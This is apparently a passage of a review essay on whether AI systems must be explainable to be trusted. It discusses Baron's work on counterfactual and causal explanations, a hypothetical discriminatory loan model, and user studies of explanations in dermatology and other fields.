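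Peters replies that developers can answer for an opaque system without understanding all of it. They choose the training data, test the system and monitor it. They can estimate how much a feature such as race affected the outputs, remove it, retrain the system and check again. Peters compares them with a radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan and can support her diagnosis by citing the plaques on the scan, her training and her record of accuracy. If that evidence is enough for her colleagues to trust her, similar evidence should be enough for people to trust developers.

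They also disagree about blame. Peters fears that Koskinen's view would let developers escape responsibility by saying that their systems are opaque. Koskinen answers that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for releasing tools they can't vouch for. This seems right, since a builder who doesn't know why a bridge might fall is still to blame for opening it. But blaming developers when things go wrong doesn't show that they can deserve their colleagues' trust, which is what Peters wants to establish.

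The dispute is awkward for Baron because even Peters doesn't think reliability is enough. One of his conditions for trusting developers is that they can explain the system's outputs in a way that is understandable and sufficiently faithful to how the system works. So if we place strong trust in the developers rather than in the AI, they may need to explain the AI to deserve that trust.

How much the people behind an AI system need to understand it depends on what we trust them to do. Developers can test a system honestly, publish its failures and withdraw it if it gets worse, all without knowing how it reaches its answers. But if a bank promises that its system doesn't penalise applicants for their race, either directly or through something closely linked to race, such as postcode, it has to know something about what the outputs depend on. Baron is right that our trust is then in the bank,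 but the bank can't responsibly make that promise about a system it doesn't understand at all.

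## What explanations add

Even if people can reasonably rely on an AI system that nobody can explain, they may want explanations for other purposes. In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, Baron (2023) takes three of these from Sandra Wachter and colleagues. An explanation can help someone understand why a system made a decision about her, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a different result. Baron asks how well current explanations serve these purposes.

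### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and her colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to the inputs that would have changed the output. In Baron's example, a bank refuses Sara a loan after a model processes her income, savings, age, debts and other details. The bank tells her she would have got the loan with a somewhat higher income, or with more savings.

The method looks for the smallest change that would have given the desired result. It searches for altered data x′ that minimise

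λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is Sara's actual data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data and y′ is the output she wanted. The first term penalises altered data that miss this output, and a large weight λ makes the penalty decisive. The second term, d, adds up the changes to all the inputs after dividing each by how much that input typically varies among applicants. This puts dollars and years on a common scale.

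A true counterfactual doesn't always identify a cause. If you hadn't written the letter "a", you wouldn't have written "party", but writing the "a" didn't cause you to write the word. Baron therefore tests these explanations against an account of causation developed by Judea Pearl and James Woodward. On this account, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all the other variables stay fixed. Sara's income caused the refusal if some other possible income, however far from what she earns, would have got her the loan with the rest of her data unchanged.

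Baron then defines two guarantees that a method of explanation might offer. *Basic causal certification* guarantees that the information it gives is always causal, and *complete causal certification* guarantees that it always gives all the causes. Counterfactual explanations provide the basic guarantee, because if changing certain inputs flips the output, those inputs are a cause, at least jointly. They don't provide the complete one, because the method reports only the nearest changes, and another input might flip the output at a more distant value. Users therefore get at least partial causal understanding, but no assurance that it is full.

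### A refused loan

An invented example, not one of Baron's, shows why it can matter when an explanation leaves out a cause. A lender scores applicants by their income in thousands of dollars, subtracts 10 points for members of group G, and approves scores of 60 or more. A member of G who earns $65,000 scores 55, so the lender refuses her and explains, "With $70,000 you would have passed."

This is true, and it gives her something to aim for. But she would also have passed with her present income if she hadn't belonged to G, because she would have scored 65. Her group membership was also a cause of the refusal, and the explanation leaves it out.

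The lender needn't have intended this. Suppose its software divides differences in income by 10,000 and counts a change of group as 1. The extra 5,000 is then a distance of 0.5, so the software reports income and leaves out the group. Many versions of the method also exclude changes that a person can't make, which is sensible for giving advice but removes characteristics such as race. Baron also imagines a dishonest bank that chooses its measure of distance so that changes to race always count as more distant than other changes.

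An applicant who thinks her income was the only cause sees no grounds to contest the decision. She may spend two years working towards an income of 70,000 while people outside G get loans on 60,000. If she knew about the deduction, she could complain of discrimination, and the lender couldn't defend itself by saying that what it told her was true. Contesting a decision is often expensive, so applicants also benefit from learning that a suspected cause made no difference, which they can learn only from a complete list of causes.

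Some causes work only in combination. A member of G who earns 45,000 scores 35 and fails. Outside the group, she would score 45 and still fail. If she earned 60,000, she would fail as a member but pass as a non-member. Baron calls an input like group membership part of a cause, meaning that changing it doesn't flip the output alone but does when other inputs change too.

As he states it, this definition is too broad. Suppose the lender also records favourite colours but ignores them. Changing an applicant's favourite colour and raising her income to 70,000 would flip the output, so her favourite colour would count as part of a cause. The definition also needs to require that every change in the combination is necessary for the result. That would exclude favourite colour but still include group membership in the case of the woman on 45,000, because raising her income to 60,000 wouldn't be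 enough by itself.

### Baron's remedy

Baron proposes giving people two lists. The first is a list of causes, which a computer makes by changing every input, alone and in combination, and recording every change that flips the output. The second is a list of advice, containing ordinary counterfactuals chosen because people can act on them. The applicant earning 65,000 would learn from the first list that her income and her group membership each caused the refusal, and from the second that she would be accepted with an income of 70,000.

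Sara needs both because a complete list of causes can be useless as advice. Her debts might count as a cause only because she would have got the loan with no debt at all, and she may be unable to pay off 200,000. Since the list of causes could be very long, Baron suggests a searchable database where applicants could look up race or age.

He admits nobody has shown that computers can produce such lists in a reasonable time. A model with 20 inputs has 1,048,575 possible combinations of inputs to check, before trying different values for each, and one with 30 has more than a billion. The remedy suits loan applications much better than medical images, because a model that reads X-rays takes thousands of pixels as inputs, and a list of pixels wouldn't tell a doctor much anyway.

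Even a complete list covers only the inputs the model receives. If the lender stopped recording group membership and instead deducted 10 points for certain postcodes, the list would include the postcode. The applicant would have to find out for herself that most people who live there belong to G. Baron says explicitly that he is concerned with what happens in the model, not with how income, race and postcode are related in society.

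Baron is now developing the approach with the psychologist Piers Howe and the computer scientist Liz Sonenberg in a University of Melbourne project he leads, *An Interventionist Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Interventionism is philosophers' name for Woodward's theory. The team plans to compare interventionist explanations with counterfactual ones by having users rate them, and the university has not yet reported any results. Ratings will show which explanations people like, but Baron warns in his own paper that people can feel they understand something when they don't. To find out whether interventionist explanations give people more true beliefs about causes, the team would also have to test what participants had learned.

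### Why the two papers are compatible

In 2023 Baron wrote that confidence in causal information can be a basis for trust. This is compatible with his 2025 argument, which allows that explanations can support trust without being necessary for it.

The earlier paper is also mostly about trust in the *explanation*. A complete causal certificate would reassure an applicant who doubts that the lender has told her everything. But she might then trust the scoring system less, because the certified list would include the deduction for her group. Baron's main argument for explanations in that paper is that they help people understand, contest and change decisions, and this argument would hold even if explanations did not increase trust.

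### What happens when people get explanations

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies selected from 1,305 published between 2017 and 2024. They found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. This correlation is weak, accounting for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The results also varied widely across studies, and about 78% of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor predictor of how a particular explanation will affect trust in a particular group of users.

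Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, so they show how much people trusted a system, not whether they should have. A good explanation should reduce trust in a bad system, as the full explanation of the loan refusal would. A weak average correlation could mean that explanations don't affect people much, or that they raise trust in some cases and rightly lower it in others.

Medical studies can compare trust with performance, because researchers know the right answers. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), clinicians trusted a system significantly more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it explained its outputs in terms like those they use. Their accuracy also rose, but not significantly. In a later experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76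 dermatologists diagnosed more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone (P = 0.013). How much they improved did not correlate with their experience.

A model's predictions can help people a great deal even without explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers estimated how far pregnancies had progressed from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. When they also saw explanations, the sonographers varied in how much they trusted the model, how much they relied on it and how well they did.

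Baron, Latham and Varga (2025) published a user study, *Explainable AI and stakes in medicine*, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

The most striking result for his argument comes from Orson Xu and colleagues, who published *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. They showed images of skin conditions to lay people, who had to say whether a mole was cancerous, and to primary care clinicians, who had the harder task of listing the diseases a patient might have. Participants worked with and without AI help, which took four forms:

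- a prediction with a confidence level and no explanation
- a prediction with similar images
- a prediction with a heat map of the areas that mattered most
- a prediction with a plain-language explanation from a large language model

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with the AI's prediction alone and that the language model's explanations helped them least. Clinicians also tended to notice when the AI was wrong. Lay people became more accurate with every kind of help, but largely because they deferred to a model that was usually right. They deferred most to the language model's explanations, which also made them more confident in their wrong answers. They found vague explanations more convincing. Zewe doesn't say how large these effects were.

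The clinicians' results fit Baron's view that people can use a system well without having it explained. The lay people's results suggest that explanations can create trust without good grounds. But the study doesn't show that every kind of explanation is unhelpful to clinicians. The 2024 experiment tested specialists, used explanations modelled on how dermatologists reason, and set a different task, and any of these differences might account for its more favourable result. A language model can also write a fluent explanation that doesn't identify what caused the prediction. By the standard of Baron's 2023 paper, such an explanation may give readers only the feeling of understanding.

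### Accuracy is not enough

Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that a more accurate system can still lead to worse decisions, because people often fail to use it well. In one experiment he discusses, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with help from an AI that was 86% accurate, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because the better system led them to put in less effort.

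A good track record is not enough for a doctor who has to decide whether to overrule an AI system. The record shows how often the system is wrong, but she needs to know *when* it is wrong, and an explanation might help her tell.

As Buijsman acknowledges, the evidence that explanations help is mixed. Showing people which inputs mattered most, or giving them counterfactuals, has made little difference to their decisions. He replies that these explanations haven't helped people predict a system's outputs either, so people probably never came to understand the system. This is plausible, but then the case for explanations rests partly on explanations that don't exist yet. A few experiments do support it directly. In them, explanations designed to make answers easier to check reduced overreliance and improved decisions.

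His other reasons have less to do with accuracy. People who dispute the reasoning behind a decision need to know what the reasoning was, and developers can correct a fault more easily if they know its source. He also draws on philosophers who argue that people need explanations to plan their lives, speak up for their own interests and hold power to account, needs that would remain even if every decision were accurate.

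Buijsman argues that institutions must be able to explain their final decisions, but he doesn't conclude that they must give up opaque systems. They can explain a decision if a person makes it on independent grounds. He describes a health insurer whose system pays claims that score highly and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI help and so can explain every rejection.

This arrangement has a weakness. Suppose the lender in the loan example approves everyone who scores 60 or more and sends the rest to a loan officer who never sees the score. On an income of 65,000, people outside G get their loans automatically, while members have to persuade the officer. Each refusal comes with a proper explanation, but because of the deduction, only members risk refusal at this income. The lender therefore has to check how the system sorts people as well as explain its refusals, which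 it could do by comparing members and non-members with the same income.

### Justification without explanation

In *Justifiability and AI*, Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and Julian Savulescu say that people affected by a decision have a claim to a justification. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which show that an act is right. Someone who gives blood only to get a free test for an infection has a motivating reason but not a good normative one, since he could get tested by his doctor without putting anyone at risk. Explanations of AI are meant to provide something like motivating reasons, but the three think they usually fail to. In their view, whether a decision is justified depends on whether normative reasons support it.

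They compare this with an appeal court, which assesses the reasons a trial judge gave without investigating what actually led her to the decision. Likewise, a hospital that uses an opaque model to rank patients for kidney transplants should be able to defend the ranking by pointing to need, chances of success and fairness. They hold that people can trust a model without an explanation if it is reliable and its decisions can be justified in this way. This is close to Baron's conclusion but adds a moral condition.

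They also argue that understanding isn't sufficient for trust. A transparent and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs might reduce a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood the algorithm would trust it less. They're right, but the example also shows what explanations are for, because a patient who didn't know about the rule would go on trusting the algorithm when he shouldn't.

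The lender faces the same difficulty. It could justify the refusal with the respectable reason that applicants on low incomes are more likely to default, and the deduction would stay hidden. *Justifiability and AI* allows for this sort of case in its comparison with appeal courts, where it makes an exception for a judge who took a bribe. If group membership should never count against an applicant, a lender can't justify a refusal without some of the causal information that Baron wants to provide.

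Both papers argue that institutions may use opaque systems, but that people should be able to give reasons for the resulting decisions. They disagree about how closely the system may be involved in those decisions. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu would let a model rank the kidney patients if the hospital could defend the ranking afterwards. Buijsman would avoid this because the model's output would nearly be the decision, and staff could do little more than check it. His view is safer where people tend to defer to the system, though theirs is more practical where no person could decide as well without it.

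### Baron's concession

At the end of the ABC interview, Rutledge asked whether getting used to trusting unexplained AI might make people more willing to accept unexplained decisions from governments. Baron suspected the influence ran the other way. Governments and large companies are already so complex that people have become used to relying on things they don't understand, and he thinks this gets them into trouble.

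He then acknowledged that it might be better for people to change the habit and refuse to rely on sufficiently complex systems until they understood them. Life would become less efficient, but a society that used more explainable systems might be morally healthier. He thought the Australian government might have had this in mind when it asked for explainable uses of AI. He said the choice was increasingly a political one about how people want to relate to their governments and institutions.
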